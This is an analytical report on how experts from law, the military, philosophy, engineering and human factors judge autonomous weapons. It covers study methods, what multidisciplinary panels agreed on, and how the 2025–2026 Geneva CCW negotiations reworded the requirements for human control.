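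Even with a well-chosen sample, researchers can mistake an employer's influence for that of a field. Peter Asaro, another of Verdiesen's six experts, is a philosopher, and her thesis lists him as a member of a campaign to ban killer robots. If he objects to a weapon, the reason could be his training, his campaign work or a conviction he held before either. Similarly, a lawyer who advises a defence ministry may share more assumptions with the officers there than with a human rights lawyer. If every lawyer in a study works for a ministry and every philosopher for a university, no statistical method can separate the effect of the field from that of the employer.

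### What people think they are judging

Verdiesen and colleagues asked whether "the drone" was to blame. The phrase is clear enough for an autonomous drone, but with a human-operated one, some participants may have included the operator and others may have thought only of the aircraft. The defence staff and the civilians could therefore have blamed the same people and still given different numbers. The survey also treated trust and confidence as separate values, although the trust statement was that the drone "can be trusted to take the correct actions in the future" and the confidence statement was that the participant was confident it would.

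The definition of "autonomous weapon" varies even more between studies. Verdiesen and colleagues use a Dutch definition under which nobody can stop the weapon's attack once it has begun. Schipper prefers a broader definition that also covers weapons with a human in or on the loop. A Dutch officer could reasonably reject weapons that meet the first definition and accept many that meet the second.

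Examples bring associations with them, even when researchers avoid films. The twelve-expert study used a clip from *Terminator* and a weapon from a campaign film. Verdiesen's pilot participants only read a text, but one still wrote that it reminded them of *Eye in the Sky*, a 2015 film in which officials argue about a drone strike that could kill a girl. For her expert interviews, Verdiesen asked people to choose three photographs themselves. This avoided imposing her own pictures and led to rich conversations, but it also meant that the six experts were responding to different images.

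Readers also fill in what a short description leaves out. The Mosul story omits whether the drone or its operator could have seen the children. Someone who imagines an operator watching them on a screen will judge the strike very differently from someone who imagines them hidden behind a wall, and a fighter pilot and a philosopher may well imagine different things. In a pilot with 510 people, support for the drone was much lower if bystanders died. The main study used only the version with the dead children, because the effects were clearest there. The defence staff were therefore rating a drone that had just killed five children when they gave it 41 out of 100 for trust, and they might trust most of the drones they work with much more.

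### What researchers do with the answers

Verdiesen and a fellow student coded her six interviews separately and kept the 22 values that both had found, which helps protect against one person's misreading. Four of the 22 were directly about control: being in control, being able to intervene at all times, being able to recall the weapons, and meaningful human control itself. None of the four became one of the nine statements in the final survey. Verdiesen acknowledges that the final selection rested on the researchers' judgement and not on an objective method. As a result, the survey hardly measures control, even though her experts talked about it a lot.

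How researchers group remarks can also create or hide differences between fields. Suppose a lawyer talks about "foreseeing the effects" and an engineer about "predictable behaviour". A researcher who files both under "predictability" will report agreement, while one who keeps them apart will report that lawyers and engineers care about different things. Both choices are defensible, though a weapon can behave exactly as its engineers predicted and still have effects on civilians that nobody foresaw. Coders should at least not know which field a remark came from, or they may find the contrast they expect.

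A Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, can produce the agreement it reports. Suppose 20 experts consider the statement that every autonomous weapon must have an abort function. In the first round, 12 agree and eight do not, and six of those eight are lawyers. In the next round, two of the eight change their answer because they are tired of being in the minority, and another three of the eight drop out. Now 14 out of 17 agree, which raises the share from 60% to 82%. If the organisers had set the threshold for consensus at 75%, they can now report consensus, although nobody has offered a new argument and the result no longer shows the lawyers' objection.

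The organisers may also reword a statement until everyone can accept it. "People should keep an appropriate degree of control" would probably get close to 100% agreement from almost any panel, because each member can decide what "appropriate" means.

Delphi studies are still useful, since experts sometimes change their minds for good reasons. But comparing fields requires the first-round answers, broken down by field, and the number of people who dropped out. A comparison group that answers the same questions twice without seeing anyone else's answers would also help. If its members also move closer together, seeing other people's answers cannot be the whole explanation.

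### Three philosophers and four engineers

Small samples cause trouble even when everything else goes well. Suppose three philosophers and four engineers rate how wrong a weapon is from 1 to 5. The usual 95% interval for the difference between their averages extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

margin = *t* × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings within each group. The multiplier *t* allows for the uncertainty of small samples and is 2.57 for seven people in two groups. A standard deviation of 1.2 is a plausible assumption for a question on which people disagree. The result is:

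2.57 × 1.2 × √(1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 2.4

If the philosophers average 4 and the engineers 2.5, the difference is 1.5 points and the interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.9. The true difference could then be almost the full width of the scale, or the engineers could actually be the stricter group. Larger groups narrow the interval slowly:

| People in each group | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | ±2.4 |
| 10 | ±1.1 |
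| 20 | ±0.8 |
| 46 | ±0.5 |
| 100 | ±0.3 |

Asking the same people about more weapons does not make up for having too few people from each field. Three philosophers who rate eight systems supply 24 ratings, but if one of them is unusually strict, all eight averages will be too high.

Asking more questions also makes chance findings more likely. Eight systems and three pairs of fields give 24 possible comparisons. If each carries a 5% risk of a false positive, a researcher should expect about one apparent difference even if the fields do not differ. The interval calculation also assumes that the seven people are a random sample of their professions, but researchers usually pick experts who are prominent or people they already know.

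Large samples can mislead in the opposite way, by making a small difference look important. Suppose philosophers are truly stricter than engineers by half a point on average. A study with several hundred people would detect that easily. But if the standard deviation is still 1.2 and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen philosopher would be stricter than a randomly chosen engineer only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the fields did not differ. Field would account for about 4% of the variation in their ratings, so it would be a poor guide to what a particular person thinks.

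### What each method can find

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness for comparing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People can raise concerns that the researcher had not thought of | Follow-up questions vary, and samples are usually small |
| Repertory grids | People name their own distinctions and then apply them to every example | The same label can stand for different scales |
| Delphi studies | Show what people can accept after hearing from each other | Later rounds can remove the differences between fields |
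| Experiments with varied scenarios | Show which detail of a weapon changes a judgement | The researcher may leave out the detail that matters most |

The methods work best in sequence. Interviews or grids can first establish what people in each field care about. An experiment can then vary those concerns one at a time with a much larger group, and a Delphi study can follow if the aim is a common position. Verdiesen went through the first two stages, running an online survey of values, six interviews and two pilots before her main experiment. Even so, her questionnaire left out the concern with control that had come up in the interviews.

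Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to become lawyers, so even a very large experiment cannot establish that a person's field caused their judgement. They can conclude that a drone's autonomy caused the higher anxiety because they can randomly assign who reads about an autonomous drone.

### A study that could separate fields from persons

A better study might recruit 50 people from each of five fields: law, the military, philosophy, engineering or AI, and human factors. That would be enough to estimate a difference between any two fields to within about half a point. In each field, half the participants would work for armed forces, defence ministries or arms companies and half would not. Serving officers all work for the military, so recently retired officers in civilian jobs could make up the other half of that group. Every field would need people from at least three countries.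 The researchers would invite people at random from professional lists and record who refused. They would need to send nearly 1,500 invitations if the response rate matched the machine learning survey's 17%.

Everyone would judge versions of the same loitering weapon, described in text without film clips or photographs. Five features would vary:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
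| Target | A military radar | A named person |
| Surroundings | Uninhabited desert | A town |
| Search time | Ten minutes | Two hours |
| Recall | The operator can call it off | Nobody can |
| Wrong matches in tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

This gives 32 combinations. If each person judged eight of them, the study would have 2,000 ratings, or about 62 for each combination, including about 12 from each field. Before seeing the details, participants would write down what they wanted to know about the weapon. They would then answer separate questions about how much control people have over it and whether using it would be acceptable. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would receive a definition of control. If that half disagreed much less than the other half, much of the disagreement would be about what "control" means.

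Participants would judge a few of the same weapons again two weeks later. Someone who rates a weapon 2 the first time and 4 the second has no settled view that their field could explain, and counting that change as disagreement between people would be a mistake.

The analysis would split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + weapon + field + person + field × weapon + remainder

"Person" stands for how strict an individual is compared with others in the same field, and "field" for how strict the field is overall. "Field × weapon" covers cases where people in a field react unusually to a particular feature, such as lawyers changing their ratings more than engineers do when the weapon moves from desert to town. If the variance between fields were 0.1 and the variance between people within a field were 0.9, field would account for a tenth of the stable differences in strictness.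 The researchers could then add terms for employer and country and check whether field still accounted for a tenth.

A simple check would be to have a computer guess people's fields from their answers. With five fields of equal size, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the computer were right 60% of the time using lists of what people wanted to know, but only 25% of the time using their verdicts, that would suggest that a person's field strongly affects what they look for but barely affects what they conclude. A study that recorded only verdicts would miss the effect on what people look for.

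Even a large and robust difference between fields would not show that training caused it. Someone who is uneasy about weapons may choose philosophy over defence engineering, and would have judged the munition harshly before any training. Researchers could follow law and engineering students from their first year to their last and see whether their judgements diverge. A quicker test would give a random half of the engineers the lawyer's questions about precautions in attack before they rate the weapons. If their ratings moved towards the lawyers', the questions must have had some effect. If their ratings did not move, the student study would still be worth doing, because reading a checklist for ten minutes is very different from years of legal practice.

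## What have panels drawn from several fields agreed?

Panels with members from several fields have mostly agreed on practical measures. They want thorough testing, training for users, limits on how and where armed forces use autonomous weapons, and some way for people to intervene. They have agreed much less on how strict these measures should be and whether states should ban any of the weapons.

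A joint text can show what people from different fields could all accept, but only if we know who had to agree to it. Because everyone signs the same words, any difference between how lawyers and engineers judge a weapon doesn't appear in the text.

### How much agreement lies behind each text

AutoPractices, a project led by Bode at the University of Southern Denmark, required the least agreement. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes how the team put eight open questions to legal, military, technical, political-ethical and civil society experts and interviewed some of them. The team then sorted the answers into eight themes and discussed a draft at two workshops. The project had 47 participants by July 2025. The map does not record how many supported each practice, so it is a collection of proposals and not a joint position. The team also withheld the number of participants from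 each field, because people might describe their own backgrounds differently. The questionnaire defined human agency and asked how to ensure it, so anyone who doubted that every weapon needs it had little opportunity to say so.

In June 2019, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a two-day workshop with 29 experts, including Ekelhof, Asaro, Moyes and Lewis. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) drew on the workshop and further research in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which examines control from legal, ethical and operational perspectives and sets out three kinds of control measure. They present the findings as their own, not as the workshop's consensus.

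The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, came closer to a joint position. Its chair and 17 commissioners take responsibility for the commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025), but its 31 expert advisers do not necessarily share every view in it. The commissioners include van den Hoven, who helped develop the tracking and tracing conditions; Cummings, who thinks formal bans do not stop rogue actors; and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a lawyer who has called a ban on autonomous weapons a legal and ethical mandate.

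A drafting committee of five commissioners was central to writing the text. Critics tested a draft in February and March 2025, and a "silent procedure" followed in the summer. In such a procedure, a text normally stands unless somebody objects before a deadline, so silence does not necessarily show support. In *Responsible by design*, a podcast episode about the report, Sofia Romansky, who coordinated the work, talked with Assaad about the difficulty of reaching consensus.

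*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019) is a roadmap by people who openly disagreed about a ban. Arkin thinks machines may one day follow the law of war better than soldiers. AI researcher Stuart Russell argues for a ban in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and fellow AI researcher Toby Walsh has also campaigned for one. Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. The group held widely differing opinions but came from a narrow range of fields, mostly AI and robotics.

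The roadmap was harder to write than a book of separate chapters because everyone involved had to accept the same text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had published a book of separate chapters in which Neil Davison wrote about law, Scharre about security and Arkin about robotics, without having to accept each other's wording. The roadmap's opening paragraph balances the legal, ethical and strategic problems of the weapons against the possibility that AI could reduce harm to non-combatants.

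Two other groups worked together for longer. The German Foreign Office funded the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). The panel published a series of reports on particular topics, and its *Concluding Report* (2018) made recommendations to the diplomats in Geneva. In 2024, a research group at the standards association of the IEEE, an international engineering organisation, published a framework for human decisions throughout the life of a military AI system. The group's members had technical, political, ethical, legal and military backgrounds.

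### The measures that recur

To reduce the uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will strike, or at least compensate for it, Boulanin and colleagues propose a combination of three kinds of control:

- *Controls on the weapon.* These limit the type of target, the task, the area, the duration and the effects, and include a way to deactivate the weapon or make it fail safely.
- *Controls on the surroundings.* Users can keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
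- *Controls through human supervision.* Users can watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The radar munition's settings provide several controls of the first kind, and its commander can add the second by launching it only over empty sea. It lacks the third because it has no radio link. Boulanin and colleagues call for combining all three, but the third only "where necessary". A reader could therefore argue either that the munition falls short or that tight limits and empty surroundings make up for the missing link.

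iPRAW also preferred to start from control. In a statement by iPRAW, a member asked diplomats to imagine two weapons that both select and attack targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other can do more than that. A definition of autonomy would put them in the same category, although they may need very different amounts of control.

The IEEE framework covers a much longer period than a single attack. It divides a system's life into nine stages:

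1. Before development
2. Research and development
3. Procurement
4. Testing and evaluation
5. Education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic decisions
7. Operational command
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Legal and ethical evaluation, records of responsibility, training, testing and risk assessment continue through all nine stages. The commissioners conclude from this work that developers should deal with risks early and not leave them to users, who can do little about a badly designed system. For the munition, this means that an engineer must decide years before a war whether to include a radio link. Without one, a conscientious commander can only decide not to launch.

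The later texts cover testing and training in the most detail. The commissioners want armies to test AI systems as rigorously as other safety-critical systems, and to retest them after significant updates. They also suggest measures of "human readiness" to establish whether people are ready to use a system, as well as whether the system works. AutoPractices participants wanted tests of how people interact with a system, including in ambiguous situations, and limits on how long an army may use a system before retesting it. Both texts also call for training about automation bias, a concern of human-factors researchers, although neither the IEEE group nor AutoPractices lists human factors as a separate field.

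The panels had many of the same members and sources, so their agreement on these measures is not independent confirmation. Boulanin and Bode advised the Commission. Rain Liivoja attended the Stockholm workshop, reviewed the report that followed and later advised the Commission. Russell and Walsh worked on the roadmap and became commissioners. Ariel Conn advised the Commission and was on the AutoPractices team. The Commission and AutoPractices both adopted the IEEE's nine stages. Agreement among these five panels on training is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate groups would be, though the overlap doesn't make training a bad idea.

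### One measure, several reasons

People can support the same measure without sharing a reason for it. A limit of two hours on the munition's search is a good example, because each field could defend it in its own terms:

| Field | A reason to limit the search to two hours |
|---|---|
| Law | The commander can judge who may enter the area in two hours better than in two days |
| Military | The plan is less likely to change while the weapon is in the air |
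| Philosophy | Fewer new moral reasons can arise that the weapon cannot respond to |
| Engineering | A test team can reproduce the conditions more fully |
| Human factors | The crew has fewer possible events to imagine before launch |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this sort of result an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle a particular question but leave the theory behind it open. It can be quite robust because, if better testing removes the engineer's reason, the other four remain.

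Panels agree much less on numbers. A lawyer worried about a road through the search area might want a limit of 20 minutes, while an engineer with good test results might accept ten hours. On the same panel, both could sign a recommendation for "limits on duration" without agreeing on a number.

Experts' reasons for agreeing also matter when circumstances change. The 2019 roadmap proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions, and more research into reducing civilian harm. Arkin could support a moratorium because it gives engineers time to make the machines good enough. Someone who wants a permanent ban could support it as a first step. They would agree while the moratorium lasted, but would disagree about renewing it for weapons that had passed their tests.

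### A term that each field can fill in

Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, introduced the idea of a "boundary object" in 1989. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Star and Griesemer studied how amateur collectors and professional biologists worked together at a museum of zoology in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Both groups used maps with the same outline of California. The amateurs' maps showed trails, campsites and places to collect animals, while the biologists' maps showed shaded zones of plant and animal life. The shared outline let the two groups cooperate without agreeing on what mattered inside it.

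Similarly, "human control" can mean the duties of Article 57 to a lawyer, error rates to an engineer and the commander's intent to an officer. Boulanin and colleagues chose the term partly because it already had wide support. Like Roff, they thought that the rival phrases shared the same basic concern and that people disagreed about how and when to exercise control.

The comparison is also limited, because the museum's collectors could hand over a correctly labelled animal without caring about the biologists' theories. When states adopt a rule on weapons, someone eventually has to decide whether it permits a particular weapon, and then the different meanings of human control matter.

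### Did vagueness help, or did it hide the disagreement?

People who find vagueness useful can argue that the debate might otherwise have got stuck on definitions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, Scharre called the definition of an autonomous weapon "the million-dollar question". He had seen differing definitions complicate heated arguments at the UN, although he did not think the whole debate was about words. A loose idea of human control let people move on to what users should know and do, which led to concrete proposals such as the three kinds of control.

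But the term also spread before anyone had worked out what it required. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reports that Roff and Article 36 received $104,000 for a year of research into autonomous weapons, and that one of their questions was what counts as meaningful control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, still finds general agreement that people need control but no clear standard for how good it must be. The commissioners similarly write that existing principles for military AI largely overlap in name but differ in meaning and scope.

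The disagreement often sits in small qualifying phrases. Three of the texts favour letting people intervene, yet they could lead to different verdicts on the munition:

| Text | What it proposes | A munition without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Supervision and intervention "where necessary" | Acceptable if intervention is not necessary |
| GC REAIM | Ways to question a machine's output "when operationally viable" | Acceptable if a link is not viable |
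| Nadibaidze | A continuous connection between systems and operators during use | Not acceptable |

Even the last text is less strict elsewhere, saying that the need to intervene depends on the context. An officer who expects the enemy to jam every signal and a campaigner who wants people to be able to recall a weapon could each find a sentence that supports their view.

The Commission's only core recommendation for a legally binding agreement has a similar weakness. The commissioners recommend that states agree "at a legally binding level" to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their explanation allows either an international agreement or national policy declarations, but a government can usually withdraw a declaration whenever it likes. They also note that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already made commitments of this kind,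 so the recommendation would require little new from those five. The core recommendations do not include a ban on autonomous weapons, which would have divided the commissioners much more.

The Commission's wording on responsibility could matter more in practice. One guiding principle is that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators", but the report also describes responsibility as shared among many people and groups. A lawyer may read the principle as a reminder that machines can't be guilty, while a human-factors researcher may fear that an operator who had ten seconds to approve a target will take the blame for everyone else.

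Vague wording has probably helped panels agree on some measures and hidden their disputes on others. Requirements for testing and training don't rule out any weapon in advance, so supporters of a ban and supporters of better machines can both accept them, and leaving the details until later does little harm. Limits on targets, or a requirement that somebody can always intervene, would make some existing weapons unacceptable, so vague wording on these measures is more likely to conceal a dispute. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* gives an example from diplomacy, in which Germany described the guiding principles that states adopted in 2019 as a "politically binding regulation", while campaigners saw the outcomes as negligible.

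### Have the panels changed anything?

The clearest effect has been on other panels. Besides adopting the IEEE's nine stages, the Commission recommends van Diggelen and colleagues' patterns for dividing moral tasks between people and machines, and the Delft group's moral limits on where a system may operate. It also recommends that a machine flag "hard choices", in which no option is clearly better, and leave them to a person. This directly addresses the problem Kozlovski raised, but it works only if the machine can recognise a hard choice and a person is available to make it.

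States at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI "take note" of the Commission's report, in a text published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) said the appointment of one of its officers, Adam Hepworth, as an expert adviser gave the army a chance to have "a seat at the table". Hepworth could carry ideas both ways between the Commission and the army.

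None of this establishes that a panel changed a weapon's design, a military procedure or a national policy. A resemblance between a panel's advice and an army's rules doesn't prove that the panel influenced the rules, because the rules may have come first. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is older than any of these panels. National policy influenced one panel, whose commissioners cite the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI as a guide to keeping records that auditors can check.

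The same problem arises with weapons already in use. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision. These limits match the three kinds of control in the 2020 report quite closely. Ships' guns already worked in much the same way in the late 1970s, so the 2020 report largely describes good existing practice. The ICRC also warns that armed forces have begun to loosen the limits on where they use such weapons and what they use them against.

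Bode argues that practice of this sort has shaped the standard of control more than explicit principles have. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defence systems. The systems' designers have gradually given more tasks to machines, and states have come to accept a smaller human role as normal. Loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries use, may be reducing that role further. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously, STM said that its missions are carried out entirely by an operator. An outsider can't tell from these statements alone how much control anyone had.

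Contracts might provide better evidence of a panel's influence. One AutoPractices participant suggested that armies should be able to demand changes to a system, at no extra cost, if its performance drifts and weakens human control. If a defence ministry put such a clause into a contract and cited the project as its source, researchers could check whether the ministry used it and what the manufacturer changed.

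## How much expert agreement has reached the Geneva negotiations?

Most measures that mixed expert panels agree on reached the Geneva drafts, but governments then removed or softened some of the more specific ones. The December 2025 draft covered testing, training, automation bias and limits on a weapon's targets, area and running time. The report that states adopted in September 2026 still calls for control and human judgement but is weaker on ethics and on the technical properties engineers care about.

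### A group of experts who represent governments

The Group of Governmental Experts consists of state delegations, whose members may well be experts but speak for their governments. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, affirming that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but the principles do not settle how much control people need.

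In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Delegates had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", while "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects". The mandate did not mention ethics or human factors.

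Concerns from both fields still appear in the negotiating text. The *Rolling text* of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its draft of 18 December 2025, asked states to give "due regard" to ethical considerations, reduce automation bias and provide interfaces that people can understand. It also asked for realistic simulations in testing, measures against biased data, and a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects and engages targets.

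The draft already used stronger language for lawyers' concerns than for most of what engineers and human-factors researchers wanted. It used "prohibited" for weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and "must" for holding individuals accountable. It used "should", which is only advisory, for testing, interfaces and automation bias.

The draft also did not require a person to supervise the weapon, one of the three kinds of control that Boulanin and colleagues proposed. Under the draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys or disarms itself. The radar munition could satisfy this without a radio link if it disarmed itself after an unsuccessful search. The face-recognition drone would have been harder to reconcile with the draft, because another clause would have restricted autonomous weapons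 to attacking "military objects", which do not include people such as the militia leader.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the experts achieved. In a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025), a group of states wrote that the draft had benefited from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations. This is direct evidence of outside influence, but it doesn't link any clause to a particular panel. Defence ministries could also have brought some of the measures to Geneva, since the ICRC told delegates that these measures reflect existing military practice.

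### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "context-appropriate" was already a compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates in 2025 whether the term allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for example before the weapon selects a target. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 several states still wanted binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

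The draft did not contain the word "meaningful", which Article 36 had used to start the debate. UNODA (2026) lists a final-session side event whose title mentioned the "retreat" from that word.

During that session, which opened on 31 August, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" and giving context its own paragraph. "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the original phrase but only judgement in the new one, so a reader could count a timer, a geofence or some other technical limit as control, provided that a person had made the necessary judgement.

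UN transcripts show why several states wanted the change. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested ongoing human control while a weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide whether to activate the weapon.

The United Kingdom's delegate made a related argument about organisations. She said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs to comply with the law, and that human judgement is the critical part. She warned that focusing on one person at one moment could miss the governance of people and weapons across the whole life cycle. This is close to Ekelhof's distributed control, but it does not by itself require moving the word "human", because headquarters staff are also human.

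Norway called even "human judgment and control" a major concession and was very sceptical of reversing it. Its delegate argued that the text should keep people at the centre because machines are taking over more and more tasks that people used to do. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that people set the area, the time limit and the target profile, and saw no other actor who could do so. Omitting "human" before "control" would suggest that a machine could control itself.

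The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It could therefore accept indirect control, but wanted the measures that achieve it to be compulsory. It noted that these measures were already very general, with no maximum area or duration, and that some required only that users be able to do something, not that they do it.

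### Deciding and being able to act

For the radar munition, a clause that Ireland proposed matters more than the order of the words. Under the clause, people would have to make the judgements the law requires and also "retain the capacity to give effect" to them throughout the weapon's operation.

Singapore's delegate supported the chair's changes but objected to this clause. He thought it implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. He also wanted the text to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the law judges attackers by what they could expect and does not require perfect prediction.

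Norway replied that the clause did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, an air defence crew that made its judgements before switching the gun on would not need to approve each shot. Norway's delegate also referred to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. The munition's crew would find the clause harder to meet, because after launch it could reassess the attack but could not act on the result.

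The chair's text instead allowed direct or indirect control, "provided" commanders determine, from the effects they anticipate, that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate objected that "provided" could let this determination replace control. Under that reading, a commander who had thought carefully before launch would have met the requirement, whatever the weapon could then do. The delegate distinguished care, a standard for a person's conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

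Israel objected to the same sentence for the opposite reason. It thought the sentence might require a human determination for every use, and suggested requiring only that the weapon's use comply with the law. Under Israel's version, the limits the munition's crew set before launch could be enough. Ireland's version, as Norway read it, would require the crew either to keep the munition away from places where they might need to call it off or to fit a radio link.

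The adopted report has the reversed phrase, but its meaning remained in dispute. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said a few hours before adoption that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. By contrast, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said in Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) that the report reaffirmed the need for meaningful human control. Both could welcome the phrase because it does not specify who or what exercises control.

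### What each field kept and lost

The talks were due to end on Friday 4 September but ran into the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch summarised the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch published a list of what had been cut from the final report. The last column of the table is based on these two accounts and on Türkiye's statement.

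| Field | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law; legal reviews | Both remain, but the text refers to a narrower body of law |
| Military | A responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Measures for exercising control remain, and states disagree about whether they are compulsory |
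| Philosophy | Due regard for ethical considerations; responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine | The reference to ethics is gone; measures on responsibility remain |
| Engineering | Testing, checks for biased data and review after major changes | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects; four technical terms from a later draft are gone |
| Human factors | Steps against automation bias; understandable interfaces; training | Risk measures across the life cycle remain, but neither account mentions automation bias or interfaces |

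The four technical terms (predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability) are in neither the December draft nor the final report. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that they were in a July draft, so comparing only the December draft with the final report would miss their removal. Engineers' concerns therefore gained influence in the first half of 2026 and lost it within two months.

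Losing "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because if the report still prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, a commander cannot lawfully use a weapon that behaves erratically. Explainability and traceability are harder to derive from the remaining rules, since a weapon's effects can be fairly predictable even if nobody can reconstruct a particular strike. A traceability rule could have given the munition's makers a reason to add a transmitter that reports each match.

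Human Rights Watch's report about ethics is consistent with the debate. Israel had asked the chair to delete the sentence that combined legal and ethical considerations with the chain of command, which it called confusing. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The word "ethical" was removed, but the surviving measures on responsibility address part of the philosophers' concern behind the tracing condition. They do much less for someone who objects to a machine killing a person even when responsibility is clear.

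Human Rights Watch probably overstates one loss when it reports that the text now covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. In den Bosch described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording very close to an American proposal. Norway's delegate thought that proposal meant much the same as the chair's broader wording and would include human rights law as far as that law applies in armed conflict. The CCW governs armed conflict, so it was unlikely to produce rules about police drones in any case.

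By July, the text that delegates would take into the final session no longer contained the restriction to "military objects", the clause that would most clearly have excluded the face-recognition drone. The ICRC asked delegates to restore a limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Neither measure appears in the chair's summary or among the positive elements that Human Rights Watch lists.

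### Did lawyers dominate, or did states protect their freedom?

These losses may have happened because lawyers dominated the talks, so concerns that did not fit legal categories fell away. The evidence for this is fairly good. Almost every delegate argued in terms of humanitarian law. During the final session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held four workshops for delegates, which UNODA's programme describes as realistic scenarios with questions about that law. According to a later commentary on the website of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law.

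The other explanation is that states removed whatever might limit the weapons they want to build or use. Under either explanation, we would expect little ethical content to survive. To tell them apart, we need proposals that had strong legal support but would have restricted armed forces.

Two limits that reflected lawyers' concerns were dropped from the text, which suggests that those concerns did not simply prevail over everyone else's. One restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and it was removed even though the ICRC had defended it on legal grounds. The other limited the number of engagements. It was in the December draft but not in the chair's suggestions for the final session, and the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria all asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon within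 its commander's intent.

The mandate expressly called for technological expertise, yet the technical terms "predictability" and "reliability" were also deleted, and the phrase on control became more flexible. Each of these deletions removed something specific that an outsider could hold a government to.

States were also open about wanting room to act. Israel proposed adding "where appropriate" to the list of control measures, and Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity or require states to share source code. It accepted "must" only where it reflected a state's existing obligations. This helps explain why the legal clauses had the stronger verbs, since states already bound by those duties gave up nothing new by repeating them.

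At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* similarly finds that China commits to human control in its rhetoric but leaves ample room for interpretation. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points to a 2025 US national security strategy that promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and to a January 2026 Pentagon plan to adopt AI faster.

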